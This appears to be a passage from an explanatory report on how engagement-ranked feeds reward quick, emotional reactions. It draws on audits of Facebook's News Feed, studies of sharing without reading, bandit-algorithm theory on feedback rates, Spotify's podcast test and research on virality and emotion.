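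In the audit, 662 US Facebook users shared their screens on a video call. Interviewers noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each poster, and participants rated how much they wanted to see each poster's posts. Among posts from people they rated equally, those from their own racial group ranked 1.19 places higher on average (standard error 0.21). Agan and colleagues found no detectable difference in the friend suggestions that 436 of the participants also went through, and their margin of error excludes an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places.

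A repeat of the audit with 200 people in India compared Hindus and Muslims. Posts from people's own group ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed, with a standard error of 0.40. The difference for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.84 places. The evidence for an absence of bias in friend suggestions is therefore much stronger in the US than in India.

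A shift of about one place in 60 was enough to rank own-group posts in the quarter that American participants least wanted to see above out-group posts in the next quarter up. This suggests that News Feed's order followed stated preferences only loosely.

Agan and colleagues also looked at the last ten posts that each of 104 participants had reacted to or commented on. People from the participant's own group had written 59.9% of those posts, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7% of the ten that participants most wanted to see. Participants didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom interviewers asked guessed it, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a preference for their own group.

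The audit establishes that News Feed favoured people's own groups more than their stated preferences did, but the comparison with People You May Know is only suggestive evidence that haste was the reason. The two algorithms differ in much more than how carefully people choose, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The interviewers also asked a different question about friend suggestions, which was how familiar the person was, and familiarity may already reflect which group people mix with.

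### Hurried choices in the laboratory

Agan and colleagues ran experiments to isolate the effect of haste. Participants chose four films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The hurried group had five minutes, a clock that counted down in milliseconds and a warning that this wasn't much time. The unhurried group had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

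| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 981, racially mixed | 753 white men |
| Own-group advantage in choices, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | 0.8 |
| Own-group advantage in choices, hurried | 3.1 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Own-group advantage in ranking, trained on unhurried choices | about 1 place | 1.9 places |
| Own-group advantage in ranking, trained on hurried choices | 2.7 places | 3.3 places |

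In the first experiment, people favoured their own group about twice as much when hurried. The second experiment didn't reproduce this. Favouritism in people's choices didn't differ reliably from zero with or without hurry, and the estimate was smaller when people were hurried.

The last two rows come from ranking algorithms that Agan and colleagues trained on the participants' choices. In both experiments, the algorithm that learned from hurried choices favoured the viewer's own group more. The second experiment shows a bias in the rankings but not in the choices. This can happen because an algorithm that has only a few facts about each film and viewer averages over everything else, so a slight tendency can decide the order of many films. But each algorithm learned from a single set of choices, and a chance pattern in that set would carry over into every ranking it produced. The rankings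 therefore don't make up for the lack of an effect in the choices.

Agan (2025) registered two larger experiments under the same title, each with 1,600 white men. In one, the hurried group gets only a minute. The registration, last updated in July 2025, includes no results.

Time pressure doesn't always change what people say they would share. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants said they would share 11% of true news items and 7% of false ones, and a time limit made no significant difference to either figure. But they had to judge each item's accuracy before saying whether they would share it, which may have made even the hurried participants stop and think.

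### Sharing links without opening them

Many people share articles they haven't opened, even though sharing looks like a considered act. In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) tracked Twitter links to five news outlets, including the BBC and Fox News, for a month in the summer of 2015. The data covered 2.8 million shares, and 59% of the links got no clicks, as Fortune (2016) reported. Clicks also came much later than shares. According to infoDOCKET (2016), people shared more than 90% of the links within a few hours, but 70% of clicks came after the first hour and 18% in the second week. Arnaud Legout, one of the researchers, concluded that sharing and reading are "poorly correlated".

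The 59% figure is the proportion of links that got no clicks, so it doesn't show that most people share articles without reading them, as the Newseum Institute inferred in a tweet quoted in StatsChat's *Read me first?* (2018). Suppose 59 links get one share each and no clicks, while 41 others get 100 shares each and plenty of clicks. Then 59% of the links have no clicks, but they account for only 1.4% of the shares. Someone can also read an article on the newspaper's own site and post it from there without clicking a link on Twitter.

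Better evidence comes from *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. It found that people had shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them. This was more common when the content was politically extreme or matched the user's own politics, and partisans did it more than neutral users. Facebook had added random noise to the data to protect privacy, so the researchers used only links with more than 2,395 shares, for which the noise mattered less, according to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*. The result therefore describes widely shared links. Snyder pointed out that some people may have read the articles by other means.

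Someone who shares an article without opening it is reacting to the headline, the picture and perhaps the person who posted it. The share isn't necessarily thoughtless, because people also share things to show support or to start a conversation. But a platform that treats the share as evidence that the article was worth reading may be relying on someone who hasn't read it.

A small interruption can change this behaviour. In 2020 Twitter tested a prompt on its Android app that asked people whether they wanted to open an article before retweeting it. Digital Trends' *Twitter's experiment to get you to read stories actually worked* reports that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and opened them before retweeting 33% more often. These are relative increases, so if 30 in every 100 people who retweeted an article had opened it first without the prompt, about 40 would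 have done so with it. The Next Web noted that some people opened the article and then decided not to retweet it. For them at least, the first impulse was a poor guide to what they would choose after looking at the article.

### Sharing out of habit

Repetition may make sharing automatic. For *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) ran four studies with a total of 2,476 participants. In the first three, participants chose which of 16 headlines to share, all laid out like Facebook posts, and rated statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically". The researchers reported that the 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. Habitual sharers also shared 16% of the headlines that conflicted with their own politics, compared with 3% for people with weak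 habits. In the fourth study, the researchers rewarded some participants for accuracy over 80 trials and concluded that platforms could build habits of sharing accurate news instead.

The second study, with 839 participants, reported that people with strong habits shared 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, while people with weak habits shared 13% and 3%. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, a 2025 re-analysis of that study, found serious problems with these figures. They are predictions from a statistical model, not counts of what people shared. The "weak habit" group corresponds to a score of 0.87 on a scale that starts at 1, so nobody could have belonged to it. The researchers also had not screened out inattentive participants.

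Clearer Thinking then scored each participant by the proportion of good decisions, meaning sharing a true headline or not sharing a false one. Scores for the strongest and weakest possible habits differed by 3.6 percentage points, or about half a headline out of 16. Ceylan and colleagues replied that they had replicated the effect many times, with attention checks in later work, and that a score of 1 gives nearly the same predictions as 0.87. By their own figures, among participants who chose what to share before rating accuracy, the predicted sharing rate for false headlines is 7.8% at a score of 1 and 5.4% at 0.87.

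Habitual sharers shared more of everything, true and false, but there is only weak evidence that they are much worse at telling the two apart. Their volume alone still matters to a platform that treats a share as a sign of value. If Ana shares one post in three out of habit and Ben shares one in fifty after some thought, Ben's shares are probably better evidence of what is worth seeing.

### Effort, viewing time and coming back

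Many platforms have found that more considered reactions tend to be more useful to them than impulsive ones. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported that "active" engagement tends to be more valuable for retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. How long someone spends on a post is more valuable than whether they saw it, a long comment more than a short one, and a repost with added text more than one without. Bookmarking a post, following its author and registering for an event, which suggest a definite intention, are also valuable.

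In 2012, for example, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. Viewers click in response to a video's title and thumbnail, before they have seen the video. A misleading thumbnail can attract clicks, but viewers soon leave, so counting watch time reduces the reward for using one.

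This is a real objection to the simplest form of the criticism, that platforms always reward whatever takes the least thought. A company that wants people to come back next year has a commercial reason to give careless taps less weight. But the evidence is thin. Apart from YouTube's account, it consists of practitioners' observations without published effect sizes, and Cunningham and colleagues say the weights that would maximise retention are difficult to estimate.

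Longer viewing can also be impulsive. In the two-selves example, Ana views 10 posts when nothing tempts her and 19 when p is 0.9, so a platform that rewards viewing time would choose the more tempting feed, even though it is worth a tenth as much to her. YouTube's change made it less profitable to tempt people into starting a video, but didn't by itself address videos that people find hard to stop watching. Autoplay also removes a point at which they might stop.

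Effort is also an imperfect sign of thought. An angry reply takes longer than a like, but people can decide to write one just as impulsively, so the larger weight that X gives to replies doesn't necessarily favour considered reactions. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about what they do on social media, streaming and shopping sites, and found that people consider some actions much more carefully than others, even on the same platform. They suggest that platforms could use these differences. If a certain kind of post gets many quick reactions but few slow ones, the gap suggests that impulse accounts for much of its popularity, and a platform could lower its score. This method works only if the slower action is closer to what people want, which a company would have to check for each action.

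Retention is a better guide to what users want than session length, because the decision to come back is partly reflective. But it is a coarse guide, since Ana returns whether she expects a utility of 10 or of 1, and the platform loses her only when she expects less than zero. She may also open the app out of habit, or come across its videos embedded in another site, without reflecting on whether she wants to return.

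The drawbacks of tempting people can also take a long time to appear. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. The removed terms with the biggest effect were those that normally limited clickbait and ad-filled pages. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, long after a launch test would have ended, they were less active than other users.

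## Why frequent and early signals dominate what the system learns

Facebook's test ran for two years, but a ranking model has to rank each post within hours. It learns fastest about posts that quickly draw many reactions, and much more slowly about posts that people value without reacting to them or come to value later.

### How many showings an estimate takes

Suppose a post has a true reaction rate of p, and the platform shows it to n randomly chosen people. The typical error in the platform's estimate of p, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error as a proportion of the rate:

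relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(n × p))

Setting this to 0.2 gives the number of showings needed to estimate the rate to within 20%:

n = 25 × (1 − p)/p

| True reaction rate | Showings needed | Reactions those showings would bring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 225 | 23 |
| 5% | 475 | 24 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 | 25 |

In every row the platform needs 20 to 25 reactions, because precision depends mostly on the number of reactions. A post with a 10% rate collects them in 225 showings. After the same number of showings, a post with a 1% rate has about two reactions, an error of 66%, and about a 10% chance of having no reactions at all.

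The quiet post's error is smaller in absolute terms, though, at 0.7 percentage points after 225 showings, compared with 2 points for the provocative post. A platform that wants only reactions therefore already has good evidence that the provocative post gets more of them, and it loses little by not knowing whether the quiet post's rate is 1% or 1.5%.

Slow learning matters more when the platform has to choose between quiet posts. Suppose one post draws reactions 50% more often than another, and the platform wants the measured gap to be at least two standard errors wide. If both posts are provocative, with reaction rates of 10% and 15%, it needs about 350 showings of each. If both are quiet, with rates of 1% and 1.5%, it needs about 3,950. The platform can therefore identify the best provocative posts long before the best quiet ones. Models that pool evidence from similar posts need fewer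 showings of each, but the pooled evidence has the same imbalance if one kind of post draws ten times as many reactions as another.

### Two ways to treat silence

If Ana scrolls past a post without reacting, the platform can score that showing as zero, or it can treat her opinion as unknown. The choice can reverse the ranking of two posts. Suppose viewers can rate posts from 0 to 1. A post about a celebrity quarrel gets ratings from 20% of viewers, averaging 0.5. A guide to filling in a tax form gets ratings from 2%, averaging 0.9.

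| | Celebrity quarrel | Tax guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of viewers who rate it | 20% | 2% |
| Average rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score if silence counts as zero | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Score if silence is missing data | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Counting missing ratings as zero multiplies the average rating by the share of people who gave one, so the quarrel scores more than five times as high. The value models of X and Facebook work in much the same way, apart from any weight they give to viewing time.

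Treating silence as missing data stops the score from depending on how often people respond, but it assumes that the people who rated the post resemble those who didn't. Perhaps the guide helped only the few people who rated it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most of the engagement on a platform, so an average over reactions can describe an unusual minority. Surveying a random sample reduces this problem, although some people may not respond.

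### When the goal is right and reactions still matter

Even if a platform treats silence as missing and aims for what viewers value, provocative posts may keep their advantage. Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* They assume that the platform's goal is exactly the user's own utility, and ask whether a post's tendency to draw reactions still affects how often the platform shows it.

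In their model, a platform makes T recommendations to one user, choosing from K posts each time. Every post has a loss, which is low if the user values the post. When the platform shows post i, it observes the loss only with probability f_i, the post's feedback rate. This rate can differ between posts but doesn't depend on how much the user liked that particular showing. An educational post can be valuable to the user but have a low feedback rate, while a controversial one can have a high feedback rate because people reply to say they dislike it.

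Dai and colleagues follow two quantities for each post, the expected number of times the platform shows it and the expected number of reactions the platform observes. They are related by

observed reactions = f × showings

A bandit algorithm is usually measured by its regret, the total loss of the posts it showed minus the total loss from showing the best post every time. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per recommendation shrinks towards zero as T grows. Dai and colleagues take any no-regret algorithm designed for users who always give feedback and adapt it for users who sometimes give none. Each adaptation shows the selected post several times in a row and passes one observed loss back to the original algorithm. Three such adaptations differ in how long they keep showing the post, and each responds differently to a higher feedback rate.

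**With equal blocks, a post's feedback rate doesn't change how often it is shown.** Each time a post is selected, this method shows it in a block of 3 × ln(T)/f* showings, rounded up, where T is the total number of recommendations and f* is no larger than the lowest feedback rate. With a million recommendations and f* = 0.1, a block lasts 415 showings. The chance that a block gets no feedback is at most 1/T³, and in that case the method records a loss of 1. Otherwise, it picks one observed loss at random and ignores the rest. A post with a higher feedback rate gets more reactions per block, but the original algorithm still receives one observation per block and makes the same choices.

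**When the platform waits for a reaction, posts with higher feedback rates need fewer showings.** Here the platform repeats the post until the user reacts, which takes 1/f showings on average, where f is the feedback rate. A post with f = 0.1 needs ten showings for each observation, and one with f = 0.4 needs two and a half. The original algorithm gets the same information from both.

The effect is clearest for poor posts. One standard algorithm keeps testing all the remaining posts and drops one when there is strong enough evidence that another is better. Suppose that takes 400 observations. The algorithm drops a poor post with f = 0.4 after about 1,000 showings, but keeps an equally poor post with f = 0.1 for about 4,000. The user sees the second post four times as often because the platform takes longer to gather enough evidence to drop it.

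**More reactive posts get longer blocks.** The last method multiplies the block length by 1 + f. With the same T and f*, a post with f = 0.1 gets 456 showings per block, and one with f = 0.4 gets 581. Because the original algorithm still receives one observation per block, the more reactive post is shown more without being any better.

The table gives the averages for each time the original algorithm selects the post.

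| Method | Showings, f = 0.1 | Showings, f = 0.4 | Reactions, f = 0.1 | Reactions, f = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal blocks | 415 | 415 | 42 | 166 |
| Wait for a reaction | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Longer blocks for reactive posts | 456 | 581 | 46 | 232 |

All three methods have no regret when the original algorithm has none, so a company that tested them only on how well they serve the user in the long run could approve any of them. The result proves what can happen but gives little evidence about which effect is common. The method that increases showings is rather artificial, since it needs to know the feedback rates in advance and its block lengths are set to produce the extra exposure.

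An algorithm has less freedom over observed reactions than over showings. Dai and colleagues prove that no algorithm with vanishing average regret can keep observed reactions constant, or make them fall, for every post as feedback rates rise. A good algorithm must end up showing the best available post almost every time, whatever its feedback rate, so raising that rate from 0.1 to 0.4 roughly quadruples the post's observed reactions. Anyone judging posts by reaction counts would conclude that the post had become far more valuable, although the user's utility and the number of showings had barely changed.

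Dai and colleagues also simulated 100 posts with random feedback rates and utilities competing for 1,000 recommendations, and ran the simulation 100 times for each of three algorithms. Posts with higher feedback rates tended to be shown less often (average correlations of −0.33 to −0.23, depending on the algorithm) but to collect more observed reactions (0.43 to 0.74). Two of the three algorithms wait for a reaction by design, which partly explains the negative correlations. In a separate test of the third algorithm with two posts, raising a post's feedback rate got it shown less often when it was the worse post and more often when it was the better one.

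Frequent reactions are therefore a much more certain advantage on a platform that counts silence as zero, because a higher reaction rate directly raises a post's score. On a platform that treats silence as missing data, the advantage depends on details of the learning algorithm that have no obvious connection with what users see, and posts that get few reactions can even score higher.

### Silence that means "not yet"

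The platform may also have no reaction from a viewer because it hasn't waited long enough. Suppose 5% of viewers like a one-line joke, and 5% like a twenty-minute documentary but only after watching it to the end. Ten minutes after showing each to 1,000 people, the platform has about 50 likes for the joke and none for the documentary.

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) points out that the length of the delay matters less than the number of decisions the platform makes in the meantime. If a feed shows a new item 10,000 times an hour and the outcome takes a week to arrive, the platform makes 1.68 million decisions before it sees the first result. The paper gives the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks that customers will finish within 90 days. If the shop waits 90 days to learn about each new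 book, it will miss many sales, so it could instead use a proxy, an early signal that stands in for the later outcome, such as how far a reader has got after one day.

The proxy can mislead if the shop treats it as the goal, so Mann and colleagues split the prediction into two parts. One model predicts the proxy for each book and can learn within a day. A second predicts the final outcome from the proxy, and learns slowly, but from all books together. Suppose 60% of a new book's buyers reach the one-third mark within a day. Records of older books suggest that 70% of such readers finish and that 10% of slower readers do. The predicted share of finishers is

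0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

This works if the proxy captures everything about the book that affects whether people finish it. That assumption fails for a thriller with a gripping start and a tedious middle, because readers race through the first third and then give up. In simulations where the proxy was pure noise, the two-part method did worse in most cases than ignoring the proxy. When a quarter of the proxy signals were noise, it could still do better. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction for each item, learned from the delayed outcomes. With the correction, the method beat both alternatives on two real tasks, predicting activity in GitHub projects and engagement with items from an online marketplace.

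### Spotify's impatient bandit

Spotify has tested a more elaborate version of this idea on podcasts. It wants to recommend shows that people keep returning to over 60 days, but new shows have no 60-day record. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, proposed a method that updates its forecast daily as listeners return or don't. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Impatient Bandits*, extended the theory and reported a test on Spotify's users.

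The data for each listener are a row of 60 ones and zeros, starting on the day the person discovers the show, with a one for each day they listen. The reward is the sum of the row. The belief model treats each show as having a hidden average row, θ, and each listener's row, Y, as that average plus noise:

θ ~ N(μ, Σ) and Y = θ + noise, with noise ~ N(0, V)

N stands for a normal distribution. The average μ describes a typical show. The matrix Σ records how much shows differ and how a show's early days relate to its later ones, and V does the same for listeners of one show. Spotify estimates μ, Σ and V from older shows. When a new show's listeners reach day 5, the model compares their first five days with μ and uses the correlations in Σ to revise its forecast for the remaining 55.

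Suppose, as a simplified case, that shows average 3 listening days per listener, with a standard deviation of 1, and that early return rates correlate at 0.6 with final totals. A new show has enough listeners to measure its early return rate accurately, and that rate is one standard deviation above average. The model's forecast rises from 3 days to 3.6, and its uncertainty falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the correlation were zero, the forecast would stay at 3 and the uncertainty at 1, however many listeners had come back.

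Zhang and colleagues measure how much early data reveal about the final reward, and call this quantity the value of progressive feedback. To get their upper limit on the algorithm's regret, they take the limit for an algorithm that waits for the full reward, multiply it by e to the power of minus this value, and add a small rounding term. In the simplified case the multiplier is 0.8, the same as the fall in uncertainty.

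The full algorithm draws one plausible value of θ for each show from its current probability distribution, then recommends the show with the highest implied reward. A show with an uncertain forecast sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm continues to try it. Zhang and colleagues used real listening records from 200 shows to simulate this algorithm and three alternatives. One waited the full 60 days, one optimised only for listeners returning on the second day, and a hypothetical one received the full 60-day reward immediately. The full algorithm did only slightly worse than the hypothetical one. The second-day algorithm was the only one whose losses kept growing at an undiminished rate, because it learned more and more precisely which shows did best on the second day.

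The impatient algorithm needed data from earlier shows to learn what early signals predicted. When the researchers replaced the learned μ, Σ and V with uninformative values, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited.

### The test on Spotify's home page

The live test concerned a shelf of podcasts that the user had never played. Spotify scored each show as

score = P(discovery, if shown) × expected listening days, if discovered

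The first term, which Zhang and colleagues call "clickiness", can be learned almost at once, but the second, "stickiness", takes 60 days to observe. In the control group, Spotify estimated stickiness only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a fixed default value.

Suppose 4% of people who see show A start it and listen on an average of 2 days, while 2% of people who see show B start it and listen on an average of 6 days. Showing B produces more expected listening days, 0.12 per showing compared with 0.08 for A. But if both shows are new and the formula uses a default of 3 listening days for each, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.06. For at least two months, the formula ranks these two shows by clicks alone, even though it includes a long-term goal.

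The treatment group's system used the belief model to estimate stickiness from partial records, and kept everything else the same. The two-month test involved hundreds of millions of users. The results compare the treatment and control groups per recommendation that appeared on a user's screen.

| Measure | New shows | All shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discoveries | up nearly 30% | slightly down |
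| Days with listening over 60 days | up more than 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | up more than 50% | up more than 10% |

The number of recommendations was almost the same in the two groups, so the gains came from changing which shows people saw. The belief model shifted recommendations of new shows away from the less sticky half. Across all shows, users started slightly fewer podcasts but listened to them for longer, as one would expect when a system stops giving too much weight to the first click. For new shows, both discoveries and listening time rose.

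Spotify later brought the method into general use. The test is strong evidence that a platform can learn about long-term behaviour much sooner than the delay suggests. But it didn't test the whole algorithm, because the live version ranked shows by the average forecast and did no deliberate exploration. Spotify also still counts a lack of response as zero, so if someone sees a recommendation, ignores it and finds the show by searching a week later, the recommendation gets no credit. And 60 days of listening still measures only behaviour, so a show that people play compulsively and regret would score well.

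### Company tests that changed sign

People who design feeds also have to choose how long to wait for evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that the result of a YouTube test, like that of Facebook's, changed sign when the test ran longer.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
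| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the comparison group's by three months |

Facebook's change for the group it called the "minimal integrity holdout" made the feed worse by the company's own quality measures, while YouTube's change was meant to improve recommendations. In both cases, early engagement favoured the worse version. Relying on those early figures would have meant keeping the clickbait on Facebook and restoring the tabloid videos on YouTube.

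Such a delay could have several causes. People may take weeks to notice that a feed has become tiresome, and may then keep opening the app from habit for a while. A poor video can also get a click today but make the next recommendation slightly less tempting. Neither test distinguishes between these explanations.

Small effects are also hard to detect. If the standard deviation of daily viewing across users equals the average, a company would need about 500,000 users in each group for a 0.4% difference in the average to equal two standard errors. Large platforms have enough users, but keeping that many on an old or inferior feed for two years has drawbacks.

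The evidence for these reversals is second-hand and incomplete. The early Facebook figure comes from an internal document, and the later finding comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube result comes from Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the site's recommendations and is quoted in a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr. Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for either reversal. The two cases show that short tests can mislead, but not how often, because companies run many tests and people are more likely to retell the ones with a surprising ending. In another Facebook test, which gave users a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended, so the early result understated the size of the drop but had the same direction as the final one.

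### How early reactions earn more exposure

The delay would do less harm if every post kept the same exposure while the evidence came in, but on a ranked feed, early reactions change who sees the post next. Suppose two equally good posts would each draw reactions from 5% of viewers in the same position. After 100 showings each, one has 7 reactions and the other has 3. A gap at least that large arises by chance about a quarter of the time. The feed puts the leader on top, where posts draw twice as many reactions. After another 1,000 showings each, the leader has about 107 reactions and the other post about 53. The platform now has plenty of data suggesting that the leader is more appealing, even though the two posts are equally good.

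A platform can correct for this if it knows how much the top position helps, which it can measure by shuffling some feeds at random. The correction is harder when a post's high like count also makes people more inclined to like it.

The Music Lab experiment tested how much such early luck matters. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The site offered 48 songs (*Of Songs and Men*). Some participants chose without any information about what others had done. The rest could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and in the stronger version the site also listed the songs in order of downloads. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to separate "worlds", eight for each version. The worlds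 began identically and then built up their own download counts, so if a song became a hit in one and flopped in another, its quality couldn't be the reason.

Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A re-analysis, *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), reports that in four runs of the experiment, the most downloaded song had between 19 and 39.5 times as many downloads as the least downloaded song with at least one download.

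In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity figures so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs tended to regain their popularity.

The original experiment can't separate the effect of download counts from that of position, because the stronger version changed both. Later studies have tried to separate them, with mixed results. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the effect of social influence, and one experiment in a supervised computer lab found no evidence of social influence.

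On real platforms, even one early vote can affect how much attention a post gets. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions, the first within six hours of posting, and compared them with questions that got none. The sample included 22,856 questions. The upvotes raised a question's visibility and its chance of getting an answer. Because the researchers chose the questions at random, differences in quality don't explain the extra attention. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on a social news site, in which one random positive vote raised final ratings by 25%.

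*A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment on how position and visible popularity affect which news people choose. The researchers asked 370 Americans to choose one article from a randomly ordered list of ten on each of four political topics. For 204 of them, each article also displayed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. In that group, articles at the top of the list got 17.8% of clicks and those at the bottom got 7.8%. Articles with the most likes got 21%, and those with the fewest got 7.2%. Position and like counts therefore each had a large effect on clicks, even though neither was related to the article's content. The effects may be smaller in an ordinary feed, because the researchers had widened the gaps between the counts to make them more noticeable and participants had to pick something.

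The loop magnifies whatever determines the first positions, so it can also reward quality. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a model of the Music Lab in which the site ranks songs by quality instead of downloads. Social influence then helps the best songs become "blockbusters", and the outcome is predictable. In an engagement-ranked feed, mostly quick reactions determine the first positions.

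It also matters whose reactions come first. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on people with an agent-based model, which simulates many individual users. The simulated readers choose articles by political stance and position in the list. The researchers conclude that popularity rankings amplify extremism and polarisation when they reward engagement and adapt to the individual user.

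Unequal reaction rates could give a minority of readers most of the influence over a ranking. Suppose 20% of readers hold extreme views and share 30% of the articles they open, while the other 80% share 5%. If everyone opens the same number of articles, the 20% produce 60% of the shares. A ranking based on opened articles would give their choices 20% of the influence, but one based on shares would give them 60%, and the articles they favoured would start the next round nearer the top.

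## How emotional arousal raises the chance of a reaction

The readers with extreme views in the last example gained influence because they shared more of what they opened. A post can gain a similar advantage if something in it makes ordinary readers more likely to act. Psychologists looking for what has this effect have mostly focused on emotion. They study what people do with a story after seeing it, which is the behaviour a ranking model later learns to predict.

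### Valence, arousal and the step to action

Psychologists describe an emotion by its arousal and by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. Anxiety and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is just as unpleasant but low in arousal. Amusement and awe are also high in arousal, but they are pleasant.

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, proposed that arousal affects sharing because it prepares people to act, and sharing is an action. Earlier experiments had found that aroused people are quicker to get up and help others and respond faster to offers in a negotiation. If forwarding an article works the same way, an infuriating story and a sad one could be equally unpleasant and still have opposite effects on sharing. This explanation does not depend on the reader liking or believing the story.

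Emotion may also act earlier, by making people stop and look. In *The Psychology of Virality*, a review of research on how information spreads, Rathje and Van Bavel cite evidence that people notice and remember negative and high-arousal content more than other content. The effects on stopping and reacting would multiply. Suppose 10% of viewers stop at a calm post and 5% of those react, so 0.5% of all viewers react. If 12% stop at an upsetting post and 6% of those react, the total is 0.72%, an increase of 44%.

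### The articles people e-mailed

Berger and Milkman collected 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. A program checked the page every 15 minutes and recorded which articles reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list, and 20% did. Human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles from 1 to 5 for anger, awe, anxiety, sadness and several other qualities. The analysis controlled for an article's length, its author's fame and how long it spent in each part of the home page. Editors chose those positions, so no engagement model had already promoted the emotional articles.

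The table gives the change in an article's chance of making the list when it scored one standard deviation higher on a quality.

| Quality | Change in chance |
| --- | --- |
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical usefulness | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Positive tone | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

The article's text describes the anger and awe figures as changes in odds, but its chart labels them as changes in probability, which fits the regression better. The anger coefficient of 0.38 multiplies the odds by e^0.38, or about 1.46. A 20% chance would therefore rise to about 27%, a relative increase of 34%. By the same calculation, sadness lowers the chance by about 13%, a little less than the published figure.

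These results match the arousal account well. The three high-arousal emotions, pleasant or not, went with more e-mailing, and sadness, the low-arousal one, went with less. Negativity alone can't explain the pattern, since positive articles were e-mailed more than negative ones. The result for sadness is the weakest. It shrank and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when Berger and Milkman also controlled for an article's topic.

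The anger was mild. The average article scored 1.47 for anger, where 1 meant "not at all", with a standard deviation of about half a point. So the comparison is mostly between articles that provoked no anger and articles that provoked some, such as a report on Wall Street bonuses during the financial crisis. Readers also e-mailed useful articles as readily as awe-inspiring ones.

Berger and Milkman then tried to establish cause and effect by writing two versions of each of three stories. In the first, a sausage company hired either a rabbi or a farmer to promote its pork. In the second, baggage handlers either smashed a band's guitars and the airline refused to pay, or dented them and the airline offered to help with the cost. In the third, a woman had injured her hands either in the attacks of 11 September 2001 or in a fall at her office. Participants rated how activated they felt and how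 likely they were to share the story, both on seven-point scales.

| Emotion varied | Participants | Arousal, stronger and weaker version | Willingness to share, stronger and weaker version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amusement | 49 | 3.73 and 2.92 | 3.97 and 2.92 |
| Anger | 45 | 4.48 and 3.00 | 5.71 and 3.37 |
| Sadness | 47 | 2.75 and 3.89 | 2.39 and 3.80 |

Willingness to share rose and fell with arousal, as the theory predicts. But only about two dozen people read each version, nobody shared anything, and each emotion was tested with a single pair of stories. An airline that refuses to pay also gives people a better reason to warn their friends, and some may have hesitated to share a story about a survivor's injuries out of respect. The experiments are good evidence that anger and sadness can have opposite effects on what people say they would share, but weaker evidence that arousal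 is the reason.

### Moral-emotional words

Most later research has counted words in social media posts, because software can do that for millions of posts. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They looked for words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each additional word of this kind was associated with 20% more retweets. They called the effect "moral contagion".

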